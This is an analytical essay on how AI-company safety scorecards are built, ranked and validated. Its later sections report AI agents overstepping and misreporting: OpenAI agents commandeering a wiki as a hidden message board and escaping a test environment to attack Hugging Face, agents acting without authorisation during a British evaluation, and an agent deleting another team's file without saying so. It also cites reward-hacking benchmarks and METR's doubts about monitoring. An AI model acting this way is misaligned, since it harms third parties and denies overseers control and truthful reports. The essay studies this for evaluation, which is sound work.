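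Raters can even disagree about whether a practice should count for or against a company. Stanford CRFM reports that the five developers in the transparency index that let anyone download their models outscore the eight that don't in every domain. The Future of Life Institute advised Meta in December to take "a more cautious stance" towards releasing its models this way. Both positions are reasonable, since publishing a model lets outsiders study it but also lets them remove its safeguards. An equal-weight scorecard has to count the practice for a company, count it against, or leave it out.

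### Agreement with shared evidence

The safety ratings appear to agree more closely than the environmental and social ones. Five companies appear in all three safety ratings (the latest AI Safety Index, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Across these five, the AI Safety Index's scores have a correlation of 0.94 with AI Lab Watch's total scores and 0.87 with SaferAI's. The correlation between SaferAI's scores and AI Lab Watch's is 0.72.

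The two higher correlations both involve the AI Safety Index, which uses evidence from the other two ratings. Those two ratings don't use each other's evidence, and their correlation is the lowest, as we would expect if sharing evidence increased agreement.

However, five companies are too few to establish this, because the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.72 runs from about −0.45 to 0.98. The ratings also date from different months, and even the two ratings without a direct link rely on many of the same company documents.

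Agreement among the index's seven reviewers has a similar limitation, because they all work from the same grading sheets. If the sheets leave out an important fact or repeat a company's false claim, the error can affect every reviewer's grades.

### How uncertain are the ranks?

A published rank should come with an interval. Simulation is the most flexible way to calculate one. The builder chooses a plausible range for everything that could have been different, such as the weights, the scaling method, the set of indicators and the reviewers' grades. A computer then draws one value from each range, recalculates the ranking and repeats this thousands of times. If a company finishes between fourth and seventh in 90% of the runs, those places are its 90% interval. The result depends on the ranges, so the builder has to publish them too.

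A simpler method, which considers only errors in the scores, is to test whether one company in each pair is clearly better than the other. A company's best possible rank is one plus the number of companies that are clearly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of companies minus the number that are clearly worse.

Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can only assume how much reviewers disagree. If four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.75 (about two steps on the letter scale), the standard error of a domain score is 0.75/√4, or 0.375. If the errors are also independent, the standard error of the six-domain average is 0.375/√6, or about 0.15. The standard error of the difference between two companies' averages is √2 times as large, or about 0.22, so the averages must differ by more than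 1.96 times that, or about 0.42, to count as clearly different.

The table's last column applies this rule to the July 2026 scores. The earlier columns show how much the totals have changed since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which listed Z.ai under its former name, Zhipu AI.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Possible ranks, July 2026 |
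|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 1–3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | 2–3 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 5–8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | 5–8 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 5–9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | 5–9 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | 7–9 |

Under these assumptions, the places below fourth mean very little. Meta's place looks certain, but its lead of 0.44 over Z.ai only just passes the test. Correcting for the 36 comparisons, some of which will look clear by chance, would widen the intervals further. However, the same reviewers often grade several companies, which would narrow the intervals because a reviewer who is strict with all of them has less effect on the differences.

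Comparing the three editions gives a rough check on how stable the ranking is. Between December and July, the top three companies' totals changed by no more than 0.07, while the totals of the other five companies in both editions changed by an average of 0.33. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December, so changes averaging 0.33 were enough to reorder that whole group. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

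Some of this movement must be real, because companies' practices change. But Meta answered the institute's survey in 2026 after not answering it for the December edition, and xAI stopped answering it. Both companies moved in the direction we would expect if answering the survey helped their scores, even if their safety practices had not changed.

The swings in DeepSeek's scores are harder to attribute to real changes in its practices. Its total nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. In December the Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek with helping to set standards and noted that its employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. Both developments would be hard to reverse by July.

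Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined. The grades of all three Chinese companies fell in the same three domains. In risk assessment, Z.ai went from a D+ to an F, and Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek from a D to an F. In governance, Z.ai and DeepSeek went from a D to an F, and Alibaba Cloud from a D+ to a D−. In information sharing, Z.ai went from a C− to a D, DeepSeek from a C− to a D−, and Alibaba Cloud from a D+ to a D. All three companies may have got worse at once, but the reviewers may also have become less willing to give credit for Chinese regulation where a company had published little itself. Such a change affects several companies and domains together, so the errors are not independent and the true intervals are wider than those in the table.

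## Which ways of combining items and expert opinions have worked best?

Plausible changes in the weights reorder only companies whose totals are already close, but every total so far also depends on adding the grades. A scorecard's builder could instead multiply them, take the median or use only the worst. Anyone combining several experts' estimates of a risk into one number faces a similar choice.

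Combining indicators and combining expert opinions call for different evidence. Indicators measure different things, so a company can deserve a high grade for testing and a low one for whistleblowing. Experts who give different probabilities for the same event disagree about a single quantity, and after enough such events we can check whose probabilities were best.

### Five rules and five rankings

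Suppose new assessors grade the three invented companies from 1 to 10 on five indicators, where 10 is the safest.

| Indicator | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Whistleblowing policy | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Protecting the model from theft | 3 | 2 | 4 |

There are five common ways to combine these grades:

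- The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by five, so it ranks companies in the same order as an equal-weight sum.
- The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root.
- The median is the middle grade.
- The Borda count gives a company one point for each rival it beats on each indicator, and adds up the points.
- The worst-item rule uses only the lowest grade.

| Rule | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Order |
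|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.8 | 5.4 | 4.8 | Alder, Birch, Cedar |
| Geometric mean | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | Birch, Cedar, Alder |
| Median | 6 | 7 | 4 | Birch, Alder, Cedar |
| Borda count | 7 | 3 | 5 | Alder, Cedar, Birch |
| Worst item | 1 | 2 | 4 | Cedar, Birch, Alder |

Three companies have only six possible orders, and the five rules produce five of them.

The rules differ mainly in how far good grades can make up for bad ones. An extra point on any item raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount, but it raises the geometric mean more when the original grade is low, because the geometric mean depends on the percentage change. If Alder raised its grade for refusing harmful requests from 1 to 2, its arithmetic mean would rise only from 5.8 to 6.0, but its geometric mean would rise from 4.4 to 5.0, moving it from last place to first. Under the worst-item rule, good grades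 can't make up for a bad one. The median doesn't depend on how low the bad grades are, so Birch would keep its median of 7 even if its two lowest grades fell to 1.

The Borda count ignores the size of the gaps between scores. It ranks Cedar above Birch even though Cedar leads by only one, one and two points on three indicators and trails by four and three points on the other two.

None of the five rules can rank a company below one that it matches or beats on every item, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay above the other six companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index whichever rule we apply to the letter grades. But the worst-item rule and the geometric mean would give all six a zero, because each got an F for existential safety. Meta would tie with Mistral, even though Meta's published total is four times as high. Rules that heavily penalize low scores can identify the companies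 with a serious gap, but they stop distinguishing between companies once most of them have one.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Rules that use only rankings, like the Borda count, are attractive when indicators come in units that can't be compared. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has a flaw. With three or more options, no rule based on rankings alone can produce a consistent overall ranking for every possible pattern of inputs and also meet three conditions:

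- If every indicator puts one company above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single indicator always decides the result.
- The order of two companies depends only on how the indicators order those two, and not on where any other company stands.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. It treats models as candidates in an election and tasks as voters.

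Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show these flaws in real data from 23 language models tested on their knowledge of 57 subjects. One simple rule is a majority vote among the indicators. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The majority votes therefore form a circle, with no best model. They searched through sets of three measures and found at least one such circle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

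Averaging the ranks, as the Borda count does, avoids circles but breaks the last condition. In world history, adding Llama-2 to a group of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5. Similar reversals were possible in 44 subjects.

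Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a sum of grades on a fixed scale, because a sum uses the size of the gaps between grades rather than only their order. But anyone who adds the grades has to assume that a point for testing is worth the same as a point for whistleblowing. Standardising the grades puts them in a common unit, but it makes each company's score depend on the other companies again, which is why Birch overtook Alder when Dogwood was added.

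The theorem also covers every possible pattern of rankings, but real indicators usually agree more than random ones. Across many selections of models and measures, Gordienko and colleagues found that majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, against 67% for random rankings. It did so every time with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, which often conflicts with accuracy. Scorecard builders can run this check on their own indicators without any data on harm.

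### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily benchmark rankings change. In seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers on each task with random ones, which shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their order. They then searched for the mixture of noise across tasks that would change the overall ranking most.

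The more model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. The noise test doesn't apply to the eleven benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat one another, so Zhang and Hardt tested those by adding weaker models to the comparison. The correlation there was 0.61.

Zhang and Hardt's test of averages is very severe. Adding noise to a task has the same effect on the ranking as cutting its weight, and they allowed cuts of 99% or more. Few people would defend weights that unequal. When they allowed cuts of up to 90%, some model could still move by between 18% and 71% of the length of the ranking, depending on the benchmark. Their measure of diversity also has a weakness. Tasks can rank models differently because they measure different abilities or because they measure nothing well, and a benchmark with random scores counts as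 the most diverse.

Later work suggests a way to limit the problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. They defined the reliability of a ranking as

variance of lasting differences between models / (that variance + variance of the error that can change their order).

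Some models happen to suit a particular benchmark, which introduces error into the ranking. Adding tasks to that benchmark doesn't reduce this error, but averaging over more benchmarks does. With the same total number of tasks, spreading them over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The software that connects a model to its tools also affects the ranking, and using more benchmarks doesn't reduce that error. For a scorecard of companies, these results favour using a few items on each of many topics over many items on one.

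Leaderboards still use different rules to combine scores. *MMTEB* (2025), a multilingual test of models that turn text into numbers, ranks them by the Borda count. Stanford's HELM benchmark originally ranked models by their average win rate against the others, which gives the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties. A new edition in 2025 used average scores instead, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with tiny differences in score.

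One reason to prefer win rates is that they can be harder to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on, reaching a perfect score on each, to move it to the top of the ranking. On a benchmark with 24 tasks, the typical model needed 13 under the arithmetic mean, 12 under the median and 22 under win rates.

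### Fitted scales without an outcome

Fitting a model normally requires a criterion, but there is a way to fit one using only the test scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that each AI model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

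which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method can place two models on one scale even if they never took the same test.

The resulting scale accounts for 85% of the variation in another measure of ability, which is based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. Individual benchmarks with enough data typically account for 62%. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't really capture what models can do. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images.

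Some evidence suggests that fitted scales beat plain averages. Hardy and colleagues compared both with four benchmarks that they had left out of the fitting. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between rankings, their fitted scores averaged 0.79 and plain averages 0.46. But each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped on every benchmark. The fitted scores may also have an advantage because different models had been run on different benchmarks with different software, which fitting can allow for.

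In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a fitted index ranked twelve agents on computer science research tasks in almost the same order as their plain pass rates. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler scale, the Rasch model, which assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every test. If all models take all the tests, this scale ranks them in the same order as an equal-weight total. The Rasch scale still had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's published index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method and different data.

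This kind of fitted scale measures whatever its items have in common. For capability tests, that is plausibly general ability, although a single scale leaves out much of the variation in scores. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that one underlying dimension explained 67% of the variation between agents' scores on whole benchmarks but only 32% on individual tasks. For safety ratings, the common element could be openness. Grades for information sharing reproduce almost the entire ranking in the AI Safety Index, so a fitted scale might give the most weight to the indicators that best reflect how much a company publishes.

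### Why averages of forecasts are hard to beat

Economists have been combining forecasts for more than 50 years and can check them against outcomes. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes how the simple average has repeatedly done better than more sophisticated schemes, even though in theory more accurate forecasters should get more weight. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites a 2004 study by Stock and Watson, in which the best weighting schemes were often those that adapted to the data little or not at all.

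The trade-off between bias and sampling error explains much of this. Take two forecasters whose errors are independent and average out to zero, with variances of σ₁² and σ₂². If the first gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²,

and the best w is σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). Suppose the variances are 1 and 1.5. The best weights are then 0.6 and 0.4, and the combined error has a variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4% worse. Weights estimated by regression from n past outcomes add roughly 0.6/n to the best possible variance, so they start to beat equal weights after about 24 outcomes.

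The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, always with a variance of 1 for the better forecaster.

| Error variance of the worse forecaster | Best weight for the better one | Extra error variance under equal weights | Outcomes before estimated weights do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.8% | about 120 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 4% | about 24 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 178% | a handful |

Equal weights are therefore hard to beat when the forecasters are about equally good, and easy to beat when one is far worse.

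Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, add that the right weighting method depends on the goal. Sometimes one forecaster is clearly the best, and the aim is to match that forecaster without knowing in advance who it is. In other cases, the aim is to beat every individual forecaster by combining what they know. A method designed for one aim can do badly at the other, which can make the simple average look better than it is. They suggest including the simple average among the candidate forecasts and giving it more weight if it keeps doing well. This works much like de Rooij and colleagues' penalty.

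### Averaging probabilities

For rare events, the type of average can matter more than the weights. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 3.7%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 1%. The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, while the median would stay the same if that expert said 90%.

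AI experts disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each then sees separate evidence that raises their estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their average is 80%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. Forecasters who want to correct for this can make the average more extreme by raising its odds to a power a:

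new odds = (average odds)^a.

Here the right value of a is 2. If both people had seen the same evidence, a would be 1, and the average would need no correction. You can't tell from the forecasts alone how much evidence people share, so you need a record of outcomes to estimate a.

This correction is risky when applied to estimates of catastrophic risk. Setting a = 2 squares the odds, so an average estimate of 2% becomes 0.04%, about 50 times smaller. If the experts had all read the same few papers, that reduction would be unjustified.

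A related method is to use past results to correct forecasts, which may mean moving them towards 50% or away from it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of work on forecasting bots, reports that such corrections improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.25. The review also reports that 86% of winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. This would be stronger evidence for combining forecasts if far fewer of the losing bots had done so.

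### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, developed the Classical Model, the best-known alternative to weighting experts' judgements equally. Experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate for each unknown quantity, usually so that the true value has a 90% chance of lying between the low and high estimates. They also give these three estimates for calibration questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

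The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy is the probability of doing at least as badly as the expert did if the expert's stated chances were right. In a simplified version, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the answer to only four of ten questions scores about 0.00015, or roughly one in 7,000. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

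Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies. Weighting experts by their performance did better than weighting them equally in all but one study when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. As with Dawes's fitted formulas, that comparison makes the fitted weights look better than they would on new questions.

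Colson and Cooke therefore also used 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* reports a comparison of 62 studies that also favours performance weights, though those figures also came from Cooke.

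These results depend on how the test combines accuracy and information. On the questions held back, the performance-weighted answers had only about 75% of the statistical accuracy of the equally weighted ones but about twice the information. The test multiplies the two, which gives performance weights an advantage of roughly 1.5 to 1. Equal weights might still be the better choice for setting a safety margin, where a range that misses the truth is worse than a wide one.

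Critics have mainly been concerned about testing on new questions. Robert Clemen's 2008 critique was the most thorough, but it covered too few studies to settle the matter. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke 2013) discusses several attempts by other researchers to split the questions into training and test sets.

Some of the disagreement is about how to split the questions into training and test sets. Leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights when there are only about ten questions. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Splits with very few training questions are also unfair, because there are too few questions to tell good experts from bad ones.

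Cooke's results and the forecast combination puzzle are compatible if his experts differ more in quality than economic forecasters do. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. That resembles the case in the last row of the table on forecasters, where a short record is enough to justify unequal weights.

### Can short-term questions supply a record for AI?

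Cooke's weights, regression weights for forecasters and corrections that make an average more extreme all require a record of outcomes, while plain averages, medians, Borda counts and fitted capability scales do not. Short-term forecasts are the obvious source of such a record for AI, but few published studies compare pooling rules on AI questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) gives an idea of how quickly forecasters build up a record of accuracy. In 2022 the institute collected forecasts about AI and other global risks from 169 people, some of them specialists and others superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record). By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions had an answer, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

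That result gives no reason to weight one group above the other, though individuals within the groups could still differ in accuracy. If the 38 answers were independent, they would be enough to justify unequal weights for two forecasters with error variances of 1 and 1.5, but not 1 and 1.2, and far too few to estimate 169 separate weights by regression. They are unlikely to be independent, because one surprise about the pace of AI progress can affect many of them.

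Weighting experts by the long-range questions settled so far would favour those who expect fast progress, even if they are wrong about most of the rest, because a "yes" can be confirmed at any time before the deadline but a "no" only once it has passed. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved the one about the equations of fluid flow, so an expert who said 90% now scores better than one who said 60%.

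Confusing questions can also make panellists' track records less reliable. One of the panel's questions asked what share of panellists would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, so that the answers could be scored. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal argues that many respondents probably gave the probability of each scenario instead. Weighting experts by their scores on such a question would partly reward careful reading rather than forecasting skill.

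The panel has more suitable questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the latest ones include near-term results on a benchmark for the length of tasks that AI can complete. A few years of such questions could show which experts predict AI capabilities well, and whether combining their forecasts with Cooke's weights is more accurate than taking the median.

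Using the same weights for catastrophes also assumes that people who are good at one kind of question are good at the other. Cooke's method always relies on this to some extent, but its calibration questions come from the same field as the unknown quantities. Two AI experts could agree on every benchmark result for the next three years and still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 10%, because they disagree about whether safeguards will hold. More benchmark questions would not show which of them to trust. A panel would have to score them on near-term events they disagree about, such as how often models get round a particular safeguard.

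## What should a safety score predict?

Testing a company rating requires a criterion, the outcome that the scores should predict. Catastrophe is the obvious criterion, but none has happened, so the table compares it with four possible substitutes.

| Possible criterion | How often anyone observes it | Who controls the data | Connection with catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | Never so far | Probably no one, since the worst would be hard to hide | The outcome itself |
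| Lesser incidents | Thousands of reports a year | Companies, and the users and journalists who report problems | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Behaviour in tests | With almost every new model | Whoever runs the test, often the developer | Depends on the behaviour, and on whether models act the same way in real use |
| Promises kept | Whenever events put a promise to the test | The company, which writes the promise and can rewrite it | Weak for promises about paperwork, stronger for promises to stop |
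| Expert estimates of risk | Whenever someone asks | Whoever picks the experts and words the question | Unknown, because nobody can check the estimates |

Expert estimates are the easiest of these to collect but the least useful as a test. The grades in the AI Safety Index are already expert judgements, so a high correlation with other experts' estimates would mostly show that experts agree. Those experts may also have read the index, and its grades could have influenced their estimates. Dawes describes a case where a score may have influenced the outcome it was meant to predict. He and a colleague predicted how happy couples were from how often they made love minus how often they fought. The formula correlated at 0.40 with happiness ratings in Oregon and at 0.81 in a later study in Texas. Dawes suggests that the Texas figure was higher because the couples there rated their happiness after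 keeping the tally instead of before.

### Dangerous companies and careless companies

Even with a record of catastrophes, a scorecard's builder would have to decide whether the score should predict which company is most likely to cause a catastrophe or which is most careless given how capable its models are.

A review by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, shows why the difference matters. In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. (A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer didn't intend.) METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would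 detect a higher risk. METR also thought, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic leads all three of the safety ratings. If METR is right, the practices that earned it those scores explain little of why its models have been safe so far. Suppose, very roughly, that

chance of catastrophe = chance that the model is capable enough × chance that the safeguards then fail.

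Suppose Alder's model has a 50% chance of being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and its safeguards have a 2% chance of failing. Alder's risk of causing a catastrophe is then 1%. Cedar's weaker model has a 1% chance of being capable enough, but its safeguards have a 50% chance of failing, so Cedar's risk is 0.5%. A good scorecard of safety practices would rank Alder first, even though Alder is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. If Cedar's model became as capable as Alder's, Cedar's risk would rise to 25%.

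Capability may matter more than anything in the AI Safety Index for judging where the danger is today, and the company with the worst grades could be one of the least dangerous if its models are less capable. Ratings of practices therefore make more sense as predictions about companies with equally capable models. A regulator needs this comparison when deciding which company should be allowed to build the next generation.

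### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

The closest thing to a real test of such a scorecard comes from public health. The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, about when the virus that causes COVID-19 began to spread. It used public sources to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on pandemic readiness, across six categories including prevention, detection and rapid response. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

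Within a year, the Global Health Security Index seemed to have failed as a predictor. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) lists six early studies, all of which found that countries rated better prepared did worse, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.41 between higher scores and worse outcomes. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion for OECD countries.

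*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index with another measure of preparedness. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.82, but their correlations with deaths per million people were only 0.31 and 0.37, and again higher scores went with more deaths. Judging by these first results, anyone who took the scores' agreement in 2019 as evidence of validity would have been misled.

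Goldschmidt then repeated the comparison at several dates for 20 countries (large EU members and the United Kingdom). A negative correlation means better-prepared countries had fewer deaths.

| Outcome | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths per head, July 2020 | +0.52 |
| Reported deaths per head, end of 2020 | None |
| Reported deaths per head, July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Reported deaths per head, end of 2021 | −0.71 |
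| Excess deaths, July 2021 | −0.69 |

The scores stayed the same, but the outcomes changed because large outbreaks hit countries at different times. Of the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020, four (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia) were among the five with the highest a year later. Vietnam, which early writers cited as proof that a country with a mediocre score could do well, went from a handful of cases a day before April 2021 to more than 13,000 a day by September.

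Goldschmidt chose European countries partly because their populations have similar ages and their data are fairly reliable. Neither is true worldwide, and both differences make prepared countries look worse. Prepared countries tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 kills mainly old people. They also have better laboratories, so they record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose a prepared country loses 100 people per 100,000 and records 90% of those deaths, while an unprepared one loses 150 and records 40%. The official figures are then 90 and 60, so the prepared country's death rate looks 50% higher.

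*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for this in steps, comparing countries at the same level of income 300 days after their first reported case. Reported deaths showed no clear relationship with preparedness, as each 10% step up the index was associated with a death rate 1.03 times as high. Adjusting for unrecorded deaths lowered that ratio to 0.93, and adjusting for age as well lowered it to 0.90 (interval 0.81 to 1.00). At 100 days the fully adjusted ratio was 0.84, so preparedness was associated with fewer deaths even in the period when the early studies found the opposite.

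Researchers can also use excess deaths instead of official counts. Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* argues that this is the right measure for a preparedness score to predict, because a prepared country should also cope with the indirect effects of full hospitals. The study attributes most of the first-wave deaths missing from official counts to the virus itself.

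The later studies used better criteria, and the index probably did measure something useful, but the evidence is modest. The adjusted interval only just excludes a ratio above 1, and with 20 countries a correlation of −0.71 has a 95% interval from about −0.88 to −0.39. Goldschmidt also found that income per head predicted excess deaths as well as the index did, at −0.71 against −0.69. Looking up income would have taken an afternoon, whereas the index took more than two years to prepare. An AI rating should also be compared with simple predictors. If a company's revenue or number of employees predicts incidents just as well, the 37 indicators add little.

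### Counting incidents

AI incidents are common enough to serve as a criterion, but they have the same recording problem as COVID-19 deaths. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. A naive scorecard would count these against OpenAI and give a clean record to a company that had published none.

The number of incidents the public sees is

actual incidents × share that the company notices × share of those that it publishes.

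If Alder has 30 incidents, notices 80% of them and publishes 80% of those, the public sees 19. If Cedar has 60, notices half and publishes a tenth of those, the public sees three. Cedar then appears about six times as safe as Alder, despite having twice as many incidents. A company whose agents do more work will also have more incidents at the same level of safety, so the count should be divided by the amount of use, but companies rarely disclose their usage in enough detail.

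OpenAI's record shows how much a company can control what outsiders learn. Moody (2026) describes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before the public did.

Outside investigators also depend on companies for access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. To its credit, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete records after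 they pointed out gaps. There would be less evidence against a company that refused any investigation.

An AI equivalent of excess deaths would be a count that doesn't rely on the developer noticing or admitting anything. Victims can supply part of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

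Users are another source. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. A language model rated 41% of them negligible and 3.4% (121 reports) severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and popular products will attract more of them. Still, they show that lesser harms are frequent enough to count, if someone checks the reports and measures how much people use each product.

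Government testers can also find incidents that a company might not have published. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. But relying on testers replaces one bias with another, because a company that keeps its models away from outside testers will have no incidents found this way.

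### Promises kept

Promises look like a fairer test, since a company chooses its own standard and outsiders can check whether the company met it. The Future of Life Institute reports that the top four companies in its index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach danger thresholds. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do.

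On this criterion the AI Safety Index would look as perverse as the health index did in mid-2020, and for a similar reason. DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework, so they had no framework pledge of this kind to weaken. Counting broken promises penalises companies for making promises. The share of promises kept isn't much better, because a company can reach 100% by promising only what it was going to do anyway.

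A more informative test would compare companies that made the same promise over the same period, and count a promise as broken if the company rewrites it shortly before it would have applied. This would leave very few cases, but a pledge to pause is closer to the behaviour that matters in an emergency than most of what the ratings measure. Goldschmidt concluded that a preparedness score is valid only if its builders can forecast both what governments can do and what they will do. The AI ratings have the same difficulty with company leaders, and the institute itself calls stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice.

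### How models behave in tests

Tests of models produce far more data than promises or catastrophes do, and outsiders can run them. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating on a task in a way that satisfies an automatic check. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In an example Faisal gives, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

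The table compares some of the results with the AI Safety Index. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Z.ai among the makers of the open-weight models, which anyone can download. Faisal gives only the range for that group.

| Company | Place in the AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Lowest cheating rate | Another model from the same company |
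|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5) | 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) |
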